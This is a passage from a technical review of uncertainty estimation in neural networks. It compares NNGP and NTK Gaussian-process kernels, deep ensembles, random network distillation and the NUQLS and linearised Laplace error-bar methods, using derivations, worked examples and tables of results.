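| Ensemble of 64 baseline networks | 58.1 | 71.3 | 85.2 |
| NTK | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
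| NNGP | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |

For fully connected networks, the kernels beat every individual network in the table, and an ensemble barely matched them. A finite network's predictions depend partly on its random starting weights, which adds to its error. The kernel avoids this randomness by predicting with the posterior mean, and averaging 64 networks removes most of it. For convolutional networks, the ensembles performed much better than the kernels, so randomness cannot fully explain the difference, and finite networks also learn features.

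Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, breaks the correspondence with the kernel. The noise term $\lambda$ in the NTK formula corresponds instead to a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. When Lee and colleagues trained networks with that penalty, accuracy did not improve. Large learning rates also break the correspondence, because above the threshold in the 2019 theory the network moves to a flatter region of the loss and its kernel changes. Large learning rates did not change the accuracy of the unpooled network in the table, but they raised it by 5.5 points for the same network in the standard parametrisation.

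The NNGP usually did slightly better than the NTK on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, and used about half the memory and computation. Of the two kernels, only the NNGP gives the exact Bayesian posterior, which makes it convenient for uncertainty estimates. The comparison depended on tuning $\lambda$ separately for each kernel and on high numerical precision. Pooled kernels have very small eigenvalues, which rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic exceed beyond about 10,000 images. Lee and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for accuracy, so a posterior variance computed with the same value might not have a sensible scale.

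Preprocessing narrowed the gap. Partly removing the correlations between pixels raised the pooled NNGP's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.5%, and averaging over 32 randomly altered copies of the training set raised it further to 84.8%.

Later work has confirmed the split between architectures. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows with theory and experiments that, when the number of training examples is comparable to the width, fully connected networks differ from the NNGP mainly in the variance of their predictions, while convolutional networks can also differ in bias. Deep kernel machines, which learn their kernels from the data, now hold the accuracy record for kernels. They reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10 in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) and 94.5% in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and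 Aitchison, 2024).

### The cost of exact inference

Besides the $N^3$ operations for the linear system, an exact GP has to store $N^2$ kernel values. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, these take up a manageable 20 gigabytes in 64-bit precision. Computing them is harder. Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU hours for a pooled convolutional kernel on all 60,000 images, while an RBF kernel takes less than a minute.

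Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the work over many machines and reached five million examples, apparently still the record for neural kernels. They split the kernel matrix into blocks of 5,000 by 5,000 entries, computed the blocks independently and stored them on disk, where the largest matrix took about 100 terabytes. They solved the linear system with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that uses the matrix only to multiply vectors. Each step takes on the order of $N^2$ operations, and a good preconditioner (an approximate inverse of the matrix) keeps the number of steps small.

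The five-million-example run used a convolutional kernel without pooling. Runs with Myrtle, a more accurate kernel with pooling, stopped at 1.6 million examples. Myrtle takes about 300 GPU hours for 60,000 images, so at the same rate per pair of images, 1.6 million would take about 24 years on a single GPU. Approximations that use only part of the kernel matrix need less computation, but all were less accurate at this size. With 20 altered copies of the CIFAR-10 training set, the Myrtle kernel classified 91.2% of test images correctly, while a finite network of the same type reached 96.0%. On a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations in a viral protein, neural kernels beat the best earlier results on three of six tasks.

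These large runs produced predictions without error bars. The posterior mean needs one solve per class, $(K_{XX}+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, which can be reused for every test image. The variance needs a new solve for each test image because $k_*$ changes, so 10,000 test images require 10,000 solves instead of ten. An exact factorisation would make each extra solve fast, but conjugate gradients are used to avoid that $N^3$ step. Adlam and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that test variances pose additional challenges and suggested sampling from the posterior instead. Each solve could also be stopped early, since approximate weights in the minimum-variance identity can only make the error bar too wide.

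Other Gaussian processes scale much further because their kernels have structure that neural kernels lack. *Fast kernel methods* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) used Fourier representations to process tens of billions of samples within minutes. General solvers are also improving. *Have ASkotch* (2024) reports that, on 23 large problems, regression with the full kernel matched or beat approximations based on a subset of points. *BLOKS* (Vitale, Meanti and colleagues, 2026) combines sketching with conjugate gradients to save memory. Faster solvers do not remove the computation needed to build a pooled convolutional kernel, and sketching that kernel lowers accuracy.

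### Use in 2026

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, July 2026) surveys ensemble-based and approximate Bayesian methods. It includes the NNGP in its timeline and in its classification of methods, where the NNGP's category is "listed for taxonomic completeness". Its main comparison rates methods for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with deep ensembles as the reference standard, but leaves out the NNGP. The omission suggests that few people choose the NNGP as a practical alternative to an ensemble, though it is not evidence that the NNGP's error bars are bad.

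The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a close relative of the pretrained-feature variant, has performed better. It replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the earlier layers so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in feature space. Gillis and Trappenberg rate it between medium and high on both criteria, with roughly the computation of a single network. They note that such methods have only one set of features, so they don't capture the disagreement between separately trained networks.

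## Deep ensembles and the variance they lack

A deep ensemble trains several networks separately, then uses their average as its prediction and their disagreement as its error bar. Ensembles often give better error bars than approximate Bayesian neural networks, although the method has no prior and doesn't apply Bayes' rule. For infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, the disagreement resembles a posterior variance but mixes two kernels, the NNGP kernel and the neural tangent kernel. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) identifies the part missing from this variance and proposes a way to add it during training.

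### The distribution of a trained network

Let $a_\Theta=\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{X*}$ be the weights that the tangent kernel puts on the labels. The prediction of a fully trained wide network then splits into two parts:

$$f_\infty(x_*)=a_\Theta^\top y+\big(f_0(x_*)-a_\Theta^\top f_0(X)\big).$$

The first part is the same for every random start. The second depends only on the untrained network $f_0$, whose values are jointly Gaussian with covariance $K$. The prediction is therefore Gaussian, with mean $a_\Theta^\top y$ and variance $V_K(a_\Theta)$, where for any kernel $k$

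$$V_k(a)=k(x_*,x_*)-2a^\top k_{X*}+a^\top k_{XX}\,a.$$

This is the quadratic form of the minimum-variance identity without its noise term. In 2019, Lee and colleagues derived the distribution at every point in training. After training for time $t$, the weights are $a_t=(I-e^{-\eta\Theta_{XX}t})\,a_\Theta$, so the variance starts at the prior value $K(x_*,x_*)$ and ends at $V_K(a_\Theta)$. In their experiments, the formula closely matched the spread among finite networks with different initializations.

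$V_K(a_\Theta)$ is also the expected squared error of the predictor $a_\Theta^\top y$ when the labels have no noise and the true function is a draw from the NNGP prior, the distribution of untrained networks at infinite width. Under these assumptions, the ensemble's error bar is right for its mean prediction, but the weights $a_K=K_{XX}^{-1}K_{X*}$ would give a smaller expected error.

The ensemble is thus not a posterior under the prior $K$, and no other fixed prior works either. The one-hidden-layer ReLU network from the worked example, with inputs of length one and a single training input, shows this. If the ensemble were the posterior of a zero-mean GP with some kernel $k$, matching its mean would require $k(x_1,x_*)/k(x_1,x_1)=a_\Theta$. The same must hold with the two inputs swapped, so $k$ has the same variance $c$ at both. The posterior variance would then be $c\,(1-a_\Theta^2)$.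 At 60 degrees $a_\Theta=0.471$ and the ensemble variance is 0.648, so $c$ must be 0.833. At 90 degrees the values are 0.159 and 0.924, so $c$ must be 0.948. Since $c=k(x_1,x_1)$ does not depend on $x_*$, no single prior fits both angles.

Lee and colleagues pointed out that the mismatch disappears if $K$ and $\Theta$ are proportional, as in a network with identity activation and no biases. Training only the last layer also removes it, because $K$ then governs training. Each network trained this way is an exact draw from the NNGP posterior, but its hidden layers stay at their random starting values.

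### A fixed random function for each member

A wide network learns through $\Theta=K+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the contribution of the layers below the last, but its starting function varies only according to $K$. He and colleagues add the missing variance by hand. Each member of the ensemble outputs $\tilde f(x;w)=f(x;w)+\delta(x)$, where $\delta$ is a random function that training never changes:

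$$\delta(x)=\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot w^*.$$

Here $w^*$ is a second, independent draw of the starting weights with its last layer set to zero. For one hidden layer this gives

$$\delta(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\varphi'(w_j\cdot x)\,(\tilde w_j\cdot x),$$

with fresh Gaussian vectors $\tilde w_j$. The covariance of $\delta$ tends to $(x\cdot x')\,\dot K^1(x,x')$, the hidden-weight term of the NTK, which is exactly $\Delta$. He and colleagues proved the corresponding result for deeper networks, and also that $\delta$ and $f_0$ become independent in the infinite-width limit.

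The starting function $\tilde f_0=f_0+\delta$ therefore has covariance $K+\Delta=\Theta$. Adding $\delta$ does not change the gradients with respect to the weights, so $\Theta$ still governs training. The trained prediction has the same mean as before and variance $V_\Theta(a_\Theta)$. Since $a_\Theta$ contains the best weights for the kernel $\Theta$, this is the NTK-GP posterior variance. In practice, each member is trained on the shifted labels $y-\delta(X)$, and $\delta$ is added back to its predictions. The members disagree more than before because the shift cancels at the training inputs but not elsewhere.

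Observation noise takes two more changes. Each member receives its own noisy copy of the labels, $y+\varepsilon$ with noise of variance $\lambda$, and keeps it throughout training. The loss also gains a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}|w-w_0|^2$ on the distance from the starting weights. For a linearised network the penalty changes the weights on the labels to $a=(\Theta_{XX}+\lambda I)^{-1}\Theta_{X*}$, so the trained prediction is

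$$\tilde f_\infty(x_*)=a^\top y+\big(\tilde f_0(x_*)-a^\top\tilde f_0(X)\big)+a^\top\varepsilon.$$

The variance is $V_\Theta(a)+\lambda|a|^2$, which is the minimum-variance expression evaluated at the weights that minimise it. Randomised priors, an older method that Osband and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning, already used noisy labels and a penalty. That method assumes the model is linear in its weights and does not account for the difference between $K$ and $\Theta$.

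The extra computation is small. Evaluating $\delta$ takes about as much computation as three ordinary predictions, and its values at the training inputs are computed only once. Each member stores three sets of weights instead of one. He et al. also describe a variant that trains the linearised network itself, which gives exact posterior samples at any width, with the empirical NTK as the prior covariance.

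### Three variances for one observation

The example with two inputs 60 degrees apart now gives a number for each method. The kernel values are $K=1$ and $\Theta=2$ on the diagonal, and 0.609 and 0.942 off it. For the standard ensemble,

$$V_K(0.471)=1-2(0.471)(0.609)+0.471^2=0.648,$$

and for the NTK-GP posterior, $V_\Theta(0.471)=2-0.942^2/2=1.556$. The column for $\lambda=0.1$ assumes that ensemble members have noisy labels and the penalty.

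| Method | Covariance of the start | Kernel for learning | Weight on the label, $\lambda=0$ | Variance, $\lambda=0$ | Variance, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior | $K$ | $K$ | 0.609 | 0.629 | 0.663 |
| Standard ensemble | $K$ | $\Theta$ | 0.471 | 0.648 | 0.675 |
| NTK-GP posterior | $\Theta$ | $\Theta$ | 0.471 | 1.556 | 1.577 |

The order of the three variances is the same for every network and dataset. He and colleagues proved this with matrix algebra, but the minimum-variance identity gives it in one line:

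$$\min_a V_K(a)\;\le\;V_K(a_\Theta)\;\le\;V_K(a_\Theta)+V_\Delta(a_\Theta)\;=\;V_\Theta(a_\Theta)\;=\;\min_a V_\Theta(a).$$

The first inequality holds because the minimum is taken over all weights, including the ensemble's. The second holds because $\Delta$ is a valid kernel, so $V_\Delta$ cannot be negative. In the example, $V_\Delta(a_\Theta)=0.908$, which is the difference between 0.648 and 1.556. With observation noise, the same argument holds after adding $\lambda|a|^2$ to every term. Replacing $f(x_*)$ with a weighted sum of its values at several test inputs extends the result to covariances.

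The first inequality also holds for the weights $a_t$ at any earlier time, so with noiseless labels, stopping training early cannot bring the variance of a standard wide ensemble below that of the NNGP posterior.

### What a more conservative error bar implies

He and colleagues call the NTK-GP predictions "more conservative", which describes the width of the error bars, not their accuracy. The standard ensemble and the NTK-GP make the same average prediction, so their error bars estimate the same errors. In the example, if the true function is drawn from $K$, the expected squared error is 0.648, and the NTK-GP's variance is 2.4 times too large. If it is drawn from $\Theta$, the expected squared error is 1.556, and the standard ensemble's variance is too small by the same factor. Real functions are drawn from neither, and He and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot say in general when the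 extra variance helps.

The size of the NTK-GP's error bar is also somewhat arbitrary. Without noise, multiplying $\Theta$ by a constant leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the variance by that constant. For the scaled ReLU and inputs of length one, $\Theta(x,x)=L+1$ for $L$ hidden layers, while $K(x,x)$ stays at 1. A network with four hidden layers therefore has an NTK-GP prior variance five times the variance of its untrained outputs. This factor of five comes from the NTK parametrisation, in which every layer contributes equally to the kernel, and not from a belief about the function.

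Multiplying the ensemble's variance by a constant would not give the NTK-GP's variance, because the NTK describes rougher functions. In the example network, the NTK-GP's variance is about 64 times the ensemble's at an angle of 0.01 radians from the training input, but 2.4 times at 60 degrees.

### Results for regression and classification

He and colleagues first checked that finite networks reproduce the theory. They fitted ensembles of 20 networks, each with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and the erf activation, to 20 noisy points from $y=x\sin x$ arranged in two clusters. The ensembles with the added function matched the exact NTK-GP posterior in mean and variance. The standard and randomised-prior ensembles were overconfident away from the clusters, as was the exact NNGP posterior. In small ensembles, the added function made the average prediction less accurate because it adds random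 variation that takes more members to average out.

The second test used records of flight delays in 2008, in chronological order. Ensembles of five ReLU networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, were trained on the first 700,000 records. He and colleagues then tested them on blocks of 100,000 records, starting immediately after the training data and at the two, three, four and five millionth records. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones when the test data resembled the training data, and better as the test data became less similar. With all the test blocks combined, they also had lower error on predictions above every confidence threshold. With 700,000 examples and only 100 neurons per layer, these networks are far from the infinite-width limit. The experiment supports the training method but provides little evidence on whether the ensemble approximates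 the NTK-GP posterior.

For classification, He and colleagues treated the classes as numbers, as in the NNGP regression classifiers, and then applied temperature scaling. Their networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) had two hidden layers of 200 neurons. With ten members, the modified ensembles made about 0.2% more errors on ordinary test digits. They did better on a mixture of digits and images of letters (NotMNIST), where every prediction for a letter counts as wrong. Among predictions with more than 60% confidence, their error was over 15% lower than that of every alternative. The larger ensembles also came close to the exact NTK-GP predictions on both digits and letters.

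The advantage did not clearly carry over to 100-channel convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and also tested on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The modified ensembles were among the most accurate on CIFAR-10, but the methods did not clearly differ in how error varied with confidence.

That result depends on the scale of the class labels. He and colleagues multiplied the labels by a factor tuned separately for each method using validation accuracy. The spread among members does not depend on the labels, so a larger factor makes predictions more confident. When every method used the same untuned factor, the modified ensembles were slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 but did better than the others on the mixture with house numbers. Validation accuracy on familiar images gives little guidance on how cautious a classifier should be with unfamiliar ones, so the choice of factor partly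 determines which method looks best.

### The penalty as noise and a free choice of prior mean

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, proved that a wide network still behaves like its linearised version when the loss penalises distance from the starting weights, which earlier work had assumed. Existing proofs relied on the training error falling to zero, which no longer happens with the penalty. Calvo-Ordoñez et al. instead showed that the gradient of the penalised loss falls to zero exponentially fast, which keeps the weights near their start. The gap between the network and its linearised version is then of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, throughout training. The theorem requires an activation whose slope changes gradually, so it excludes ReLU.

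For the linearised network, it takes one step to see why the penalty acts as noise. Let $J$ be the matrix of gradients at the training inputs, so that $JJ^\top=\hat\Theta_{XX}$, and let $u=w-w_0$. The minimiser of $\frac12|f_0(X)+Ju-y|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}|u|^2$ is

$$u=J^\top(\hat\Theta_{XX}+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

The prediction is then a GP posterior mean with noise variance $\lambda$ and prior mean $f_0$.

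The penalty alone doesn't give a posterior variance. Without noisy labels, the variance across networks is $V_K(a)$, which lacks the term $\lambda|a|^2$. In the example with $\lambda=0.1$, removing the label noise lowers the ensemble variance from 0.675 to 0.655, below the NNGP posterior's 0.663. The ordering of the three variances therefore depends on the noisy labels. An ensemble trained as usual apart from the penalty can have a lower variance than either posterior.

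Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues were mainly interested in obtaining the posterior mean from a single network, without random variation. They train the shifted network

$$\tilde f(x;w)=f(x;w)-f(x;w_0)+m(x),$$

where $m$ is any function that the user chooses. Subtracting the starting function removes the randomness without changing the gradients. In the infinite-width limit, every start leads to the NTK-GP posterior mean with prior mean $m$. The method requires storing the starting weights, which doubles the memory. Simply starting with zero output weights would not work, because the gradients for the hidden weights would also start at zero and the tangent kernel would shrink from $\Theta$ to $K$.

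The two modifications are closely related. If $m$ is drawn from a GP with covariance $\Theta$ and the labels are noisy, the shifted network is a sample from the NTK-GP posterior. He et al. describe this as an alternative to their own construction.

In experiments on synthetic data and three large regression datasets, the trained network approached the kernel solution as the width grew. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also trained a network on a sum of sine waves and used the result as the prior mean $m$ for another function with the same slow wave but different fast ones. This lowered the test error, most of all with 20 or fewer training points. They did not test error bars.

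### Classification with cross-entropy

He and colleagues used squared loss for classification because the kernel theory did not cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the correct class, so if the network can classify all the training examples correctly, the loss keeps falling as the logits grow and never reaches a minimum. The weights keep moving away from their initial values, and the tangent kernel changes with them.

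Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two conditions under which the kernel stays fixed in wide networks, both of which give the loss a finite minimum. One is a penalty, however small, on the distance from the starting weights, which works even with ordinary class labels. Without a penalty, every class must have a positive target probability. Label smoothing meets this condition by replacing a target of 1 with something like 0.9 and spreading the rest over the other classes. The result applies to the kernel of the logits, with the softmax treated as part of the loss. The kernel of the softmax outputs does change.

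They checked this with a four-layer network trained to separate odd from even digits. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel kept growing. Label smoothing made it settle, but at some distance from its starting value. With a penalty of strength 0.01, it hardly moved, even in fairly narrow networks.

The variance among classifiers trained from different initialisations has no closed form, so Plenk and colleagues approximated it by linearising the gradient of the loss. They compared it with the Laplace posterior, a Gaussian approximation centred on the most probable function under a GP prior with covariance $\Theta$. The two have the same mean, but the Laplace posterior has the larger variance, even if the starting function has covariance $\Theta$, as with He and colleagues' added function. With squared loss, the difference reduces to $\lambda|a|^2$, the term that noisy labels supply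 in regression. Classification has no direct counterpart to adding Gaussian noise to the labels, so adding the random function alone does not give a posterior. An ordinary ensemble has a still smaller approximate variance, because its starting function has the smaller covariance $K$.

### Random network distillation

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, and reinforcement learning often uses a signal of novelty that requires less. In random network distillation, a predictor network learns to imitate a second network whose random weights stay fixed. If the predictor imitates it poorly on an input, that input is probably unlike the training data. The method doesn't use the task's labels.

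Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, showed that this signal measures ensemble variance in the infinite-width limit. Before training, the difference between the predictor and the target is the difference of two independent draws from $K$, so it has covariance $2K$. Training reduces the difference at $x_*$ to its initial value there minus $a_\Theta^\top$ times its values at the training inputs. The expected squared error is therefore

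$$\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon_\infty(x_*)^2\big]=2\,V_K(a_\Theta),$$

twice the variance of a standard ensemble, or 1.296 in the example. (One corollary in the paper omits the factor of two, but its proof and a later theorem include it.)

Practical versions give both networks many outputs and average the squared errors over them. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs of a network are independent even though they share hidden layers. Half the average squared error over $H$ outputs then has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of $H+1$ networks. This distribution is a scaled chi-squared with $H$ degrees of freedom, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/H}$ times its mean. For an ensemble of five, that is 71%, so even in the ideal case its error bar is a very rough estimate of what an infinite ensemble would give. For a single pair of networks with 512 outputs each, the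 figure is 6%.

Zanger and colleagues use the added function from He and colleagues, $\delta$, as the target, building it from the predictor's own gradients. The initial difference between predictor and target then has covariance $K+\Delta=\Theta$, and the error after training is a sample from the NTK-GP posterior with its mean removed. Adding the prediction of a separately trained network gives a posterior sample, provided that this network approximates the posterior mean.

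Their test used networks with the SiLU activation, whose kernels have no known closed form, so they estimated the true variances from 512 trained networks. With ten training points in three dimensions, the discrepancy between ensemble variance and distillation error shrank steadily as the width grew, for both the standard and Bayesian versions. The theory assumes a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the data change as the agent learns. The outputs are also independent only if the hidden layers don't learn features, so in networks of ordinary width, 512 outputs that share hidden layers may be less informative than 512 separate networks.

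### The frequentist account

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) give a rival explanation of ensembles, based on the bootstrap instead of a prior over functions. The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular dataset by repeating the analysis on randomly reweighted copies of it. They measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about a label from learning the model's parameters. They prove that a bootstrap estimate of this quantity approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows, provided that the model contains the truth and its parameters are identifiable.

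Training several networks from different seeds on each reweighted dataset lets us split the estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to the randomness of training. A deep ensemble varies only the seed, so it should capture only the training part. Jain and Bates measured this with 25 reweighted datasets and 25 networks on each (ten and ten for ImageNet). The table's third and fourth columns are slopes of fitted lines, relative to the part due to training.

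| Dataset | Training examples | Part due to data | Deep ensemble | Rank correlation of ensemble and training part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| AG News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The ensemble tracks the training part closely, and the training part is larger in every case. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty. However, their theorem assumes identifiable parameters, and the weights of a neural network are not identifiable. Their choice of reweighting also favours the conclusion, because they give every training example a positive random weight. In the kernel regime with squared loss and no penalty, these example weights have no effect on the fully trained network, which fits every label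 exactly whatever they are, so the part due to data would be zero however few examples there were. They report that their qualitative conclusions held for other kinds of weights, including the usual bootstrap, which leaves some examples out.

They also suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. Under the wide-network formulas, if the true function is a draw from $K$ and the labels are noiseless, a single trained network has expected squared error $2V_K(a_\Theta)$, for the same reason as in random network distillation. An average of $M$ networks has error $(1+1/M)\,V_K(a_\Theta)$. Five members therefore remove 40% of the single network's error. Infinitely many remove half, and only more data can reduce the rest.

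Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) go further in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, arguing that the variance of such ensembles is not a conventional measure of uncertainty. They study models with random hidden features and a trained last layer that starts from zero, with more features than training examples. When these models are trained without a penalty, the average over infinitely many of them equals a single infinitely wide model. The variance among them is the expected squared difference between a finite model and the infinitely wide one, so it measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity. Abe and colleagues had seen this pattern in practice, finding for example that an ensemble of four image classifiers made predictions much like those of a single network four times as wide.

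Earlier analyses found that this variance is proportional to a GP posterior variance, but they assumed Gaussian features. A ReLU neuron on inputs with $p$ components has only $p$ weights, so its responses at enough training inputs determine its response at a test input. A Gaussian feature's test response would still be partly random given its training responses, and the GP formula depends on that randomness. Dern and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and find that the proportionality does not hold in general.

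Their result and the wide-network formula describe different sources of variance. The models of Dern and colleagues start from zero, so they disagree only because each has its own random features, and this disagreement vanishes as the width grows. Ordinary networks start from a random function $f_0$, and the variance $V_K(a_\Theta)$ remains at infinite width. An ensemble of ordinary finite-width networks has both kinds of variance, and how much comes from each cannot be determined from the scatter alone. Subtracting the starting function from every member, as in the shifted network, would leave only the part due to finite width.

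## Error bars from one trained network's own kernel

The gradients of a single trained network at its final weights define an empirical NTK, and applying the GP formulas to this kernel gives an error bar for each prediction. This method doesn't require training an ensemble, and its kernel reflects what the network learned about its inputs, which infinite-width kernels leave out.

*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling to get error bars from one trained network's own kernel. The method is called NUQLS, short for neural uncertainty quantification by linearised sampling. The older linearised Laplace approximation computes nearly the same error bars from a formula.

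### Retraining a linear model

NUQLS linearises the network around its trained weights $\hat w$, and $\hat\Theta$ now denotes the empirical NTK at $\hat w$. In the kernel regime, the expansion is around the random initial weights and has to stay accurate throughout training, which is why the network must be very wide. NUQLS linearises after training, so its expansion only has to describe other weights near $\hat w$ that would fit the data about as well, and the argument does not assume infinite width. The gradients at $\hat w$ reflect the features the network has learned, and automatic differentiation computes them whether or not the activation has a closed-form kernel. The labels now affect the error bar because they helped to determine $\hat w$.

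NUQLS has four steps.

1. Train the network as usual to get $\hat w$.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight.
3. From this perturbed start, train the linearised network on the original data with the original loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually ten times, and take the mean and variance of the linear models' predictions.

A linear model takes slightly more computation per pass through the data than an ordinary network. But these models start close to a good solution, and in the regression experiments most of them needed only a tenth as many passes as the original network.

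The linear models differ only in directions that the training data leave free. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients $\nabla_w f(x_i;\hat w)$ at the training inputs, so that $JJ^\top=\hat\Theta_{XX}$. A gradient step on the linear model changes the weights by $-\eta J^\top g$, where $g$ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Every step is therefore a combination of the rows of $J$. The part of the perturbation that is orthogonal to all these rows changes no training prediction, and gradient descent never touches it. The rest of the perturbation disappears, because training brings that part of the weights to the same point from every start. For squared loss and a perturbation $z$, the final weights are

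$$w=\hat w+J^\top\hat\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\big(y-f(X;\hat w)\big)+\big(I-J^\top\hat\Theta_{XX}^{-1}J\big)z.$$

Multiplying by the gradient at $x_*$ gives the prediction. Its variance over $z$ is

$$v(x_*)=\gamma^2\Big(\hat\Theta(x_*,x_*)-\hat\Theta_{*X}\hat\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\hat\Theta_{X*}\Big),$$

the noiseless GP posterior variance with prior covariance $\gamma^2\hat\Theta$. He and colleagues had to add a random function to each ensemble member because their networks started with covariance $K$ but learned through $\Theta$. The linear models here need no such correction. Perturbing every weight by the same amount gives their starting functions a covariance proportional to the kernel that governs their training.

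A network with two weights illustrates this. Let $f(x)=b\max(0,ax+1)$, and suppose training on a single example, with input 1 and label 2, ended at $a=b=1$. For $x>-1$ the gradient with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(x,\,x+1)$, which is $(1,2)$ at the training input and $(3,4)$ at the test input $x=3$. Moving the weights along $(2,-1)$ leaves the linear model's prediction at the training input unchanged, since $2-2=0$, but changes the prediction at $x=3$ by $6-4=2$. A random perturbation along this direction with variance $\gamma^2$ gives the test prediction a variance of $\gamma^2\times2^2/5=0.8\gamma^2$. The kernel formula gives the same factor, $25-11^2/5=0.8$.

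We have to compute predictions for the sampled weights with the linear model. If we move the weights by $(-1,0.5)$, along the free direction, the linear model still predicts 2 at the training input, but the original network, now with $a=0$ and $b=1.5$, predicts 1.5.

Wilson and colleagues proved that, for squared loss, the linear models are exact draws from this GP if the rows of $J$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as training outputs. The GP has the trained network as its prior mean and is conditioned on noiseless labels. A similar result holds for other strictly convex losses if the network already fits the training data perfectly. Cross-entropy does not meet the conditions, because it may have no minimum and different starting points may lead to different fits. The support for NUQLS on classifiers is therefore experimental.

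### The linearised Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over weights with a Gaussian centred on its peak, whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature there. Assume that the prior gives each weight variance $\gamma^2$ and that $\hat w$ is the peak. With observation noise $\lambda$, the data contribute the curvature

$$\frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\nabla_w f(x_i)\nabla_w f(x_i)^\top+\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla_w^2f(x_i)\Big).$$

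The usual version drops the second term, which is small when the errors are small and would vanish if the network were linear in its weights. The remaining matrix, $J^\top J/\lambda$, is the generalised Gauss–Newton approximation. Using the linearised network for predictions as well gives the variance

$$v(x_*)=j_*^\top\Sigma\,j_*,\qquad \Sigma=\Big(\frac{J^\top J}{\lambda}+\frac{I}{\gamma^2}\Big)^{-1},$$

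where $j_*$ is the gradient at the test input. The mean is the trained network's own prediction.

This formula has a matrix with one row per weight, while the GP formula has one row per training example. To see that they agree, write $A=\Sigma^{-1}$ and $M=JJ^\top+(\lambda/\gamma^2)I$. Multiplying out gives $AJ^\top=J^\top M/\lambda$, and hence $J^\top M^{-1}=A^{-1}J^\top/\lambda$. Then

$$I-J^\top M^{-1}J=I-A^{-1}\frac{J^\top J}{\lambda}=A^{-1}\Big(A-\frac{J^\top J}{\lambda}\Big)=\frac{\Sigma}{\gamma^2}.$$

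Multiplying by $\gamma^2$ and putting $j_*$ on both sides gives

$$v(x_*)=\gamma^2\Big(\hat\Theta(x_*,x_*)-\hat\Theta_{*X}\big(\hat\Theta_{XX}+\tfrac{\lambda}{\gamma^2}I\big)^{-1}\hat\Theta_{X*}\Big).$$

This is the GP posterior variance with prior covariance $\gamma^2\hat\Theta$ and noise $\lambda$. The NUQLS variance is its limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

In classification, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss replaces $1/\lambda$. With two classes and a predicted probability $p$, this curvature is $p(1-p)$, so each training example acts like a measurement with noise variance $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at $p=0.5$ and about 101 at $p=0.99$. Examples that the network already classifies with confidence therefore do little to narrow the error bars.

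Wilson and colleagues argue that the noiseless version suits networks that fit their training data perfectly and avoids an artificial prior, but $\gamma^2$ has the same role in both formulas. Even when the labels are noisy, the NUQLS variance is zero at every training input, so the choice of $\gamma$ has to make up for the missing noise term. They also cite NUQLS's ability to capture covariances between a classifier's outputs as an advantage. The general Laplace formula gives these covariances too, so this is an advantage only over simplified versions of that formula.

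### How NUQLS compares with ensembles

Wilson and colleagues began with a network of 50 hidden neurons and 20 noisy points from $y=x^3$, with a gap in the middle of the data. The error bars of NUQLS and linearised Laplace contained the true curve. Variational inference gave error bars that were too narrow, and Laplace without linearisation gave error bars that were too wide. The modified ensembles of He and colleagues gave very narrow error bars. Wilson and colleagues suggest this is probably because the infinite-width NTK describes such a network poorly.

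They then compared the methods on nine standard regression datasets, with ten linear models for NUQLS and ten networks per ensemble. The table shows six of them. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalises both inaccurate predictions and error bars of the wrong size, and lower is better.

| Dataset | NLL, NUQLS | NLL, ensemble | NLL, linearised Laplace | Seconds, NUQLS | Seconds, ensemble | Seconds, linearised Laplace |
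|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
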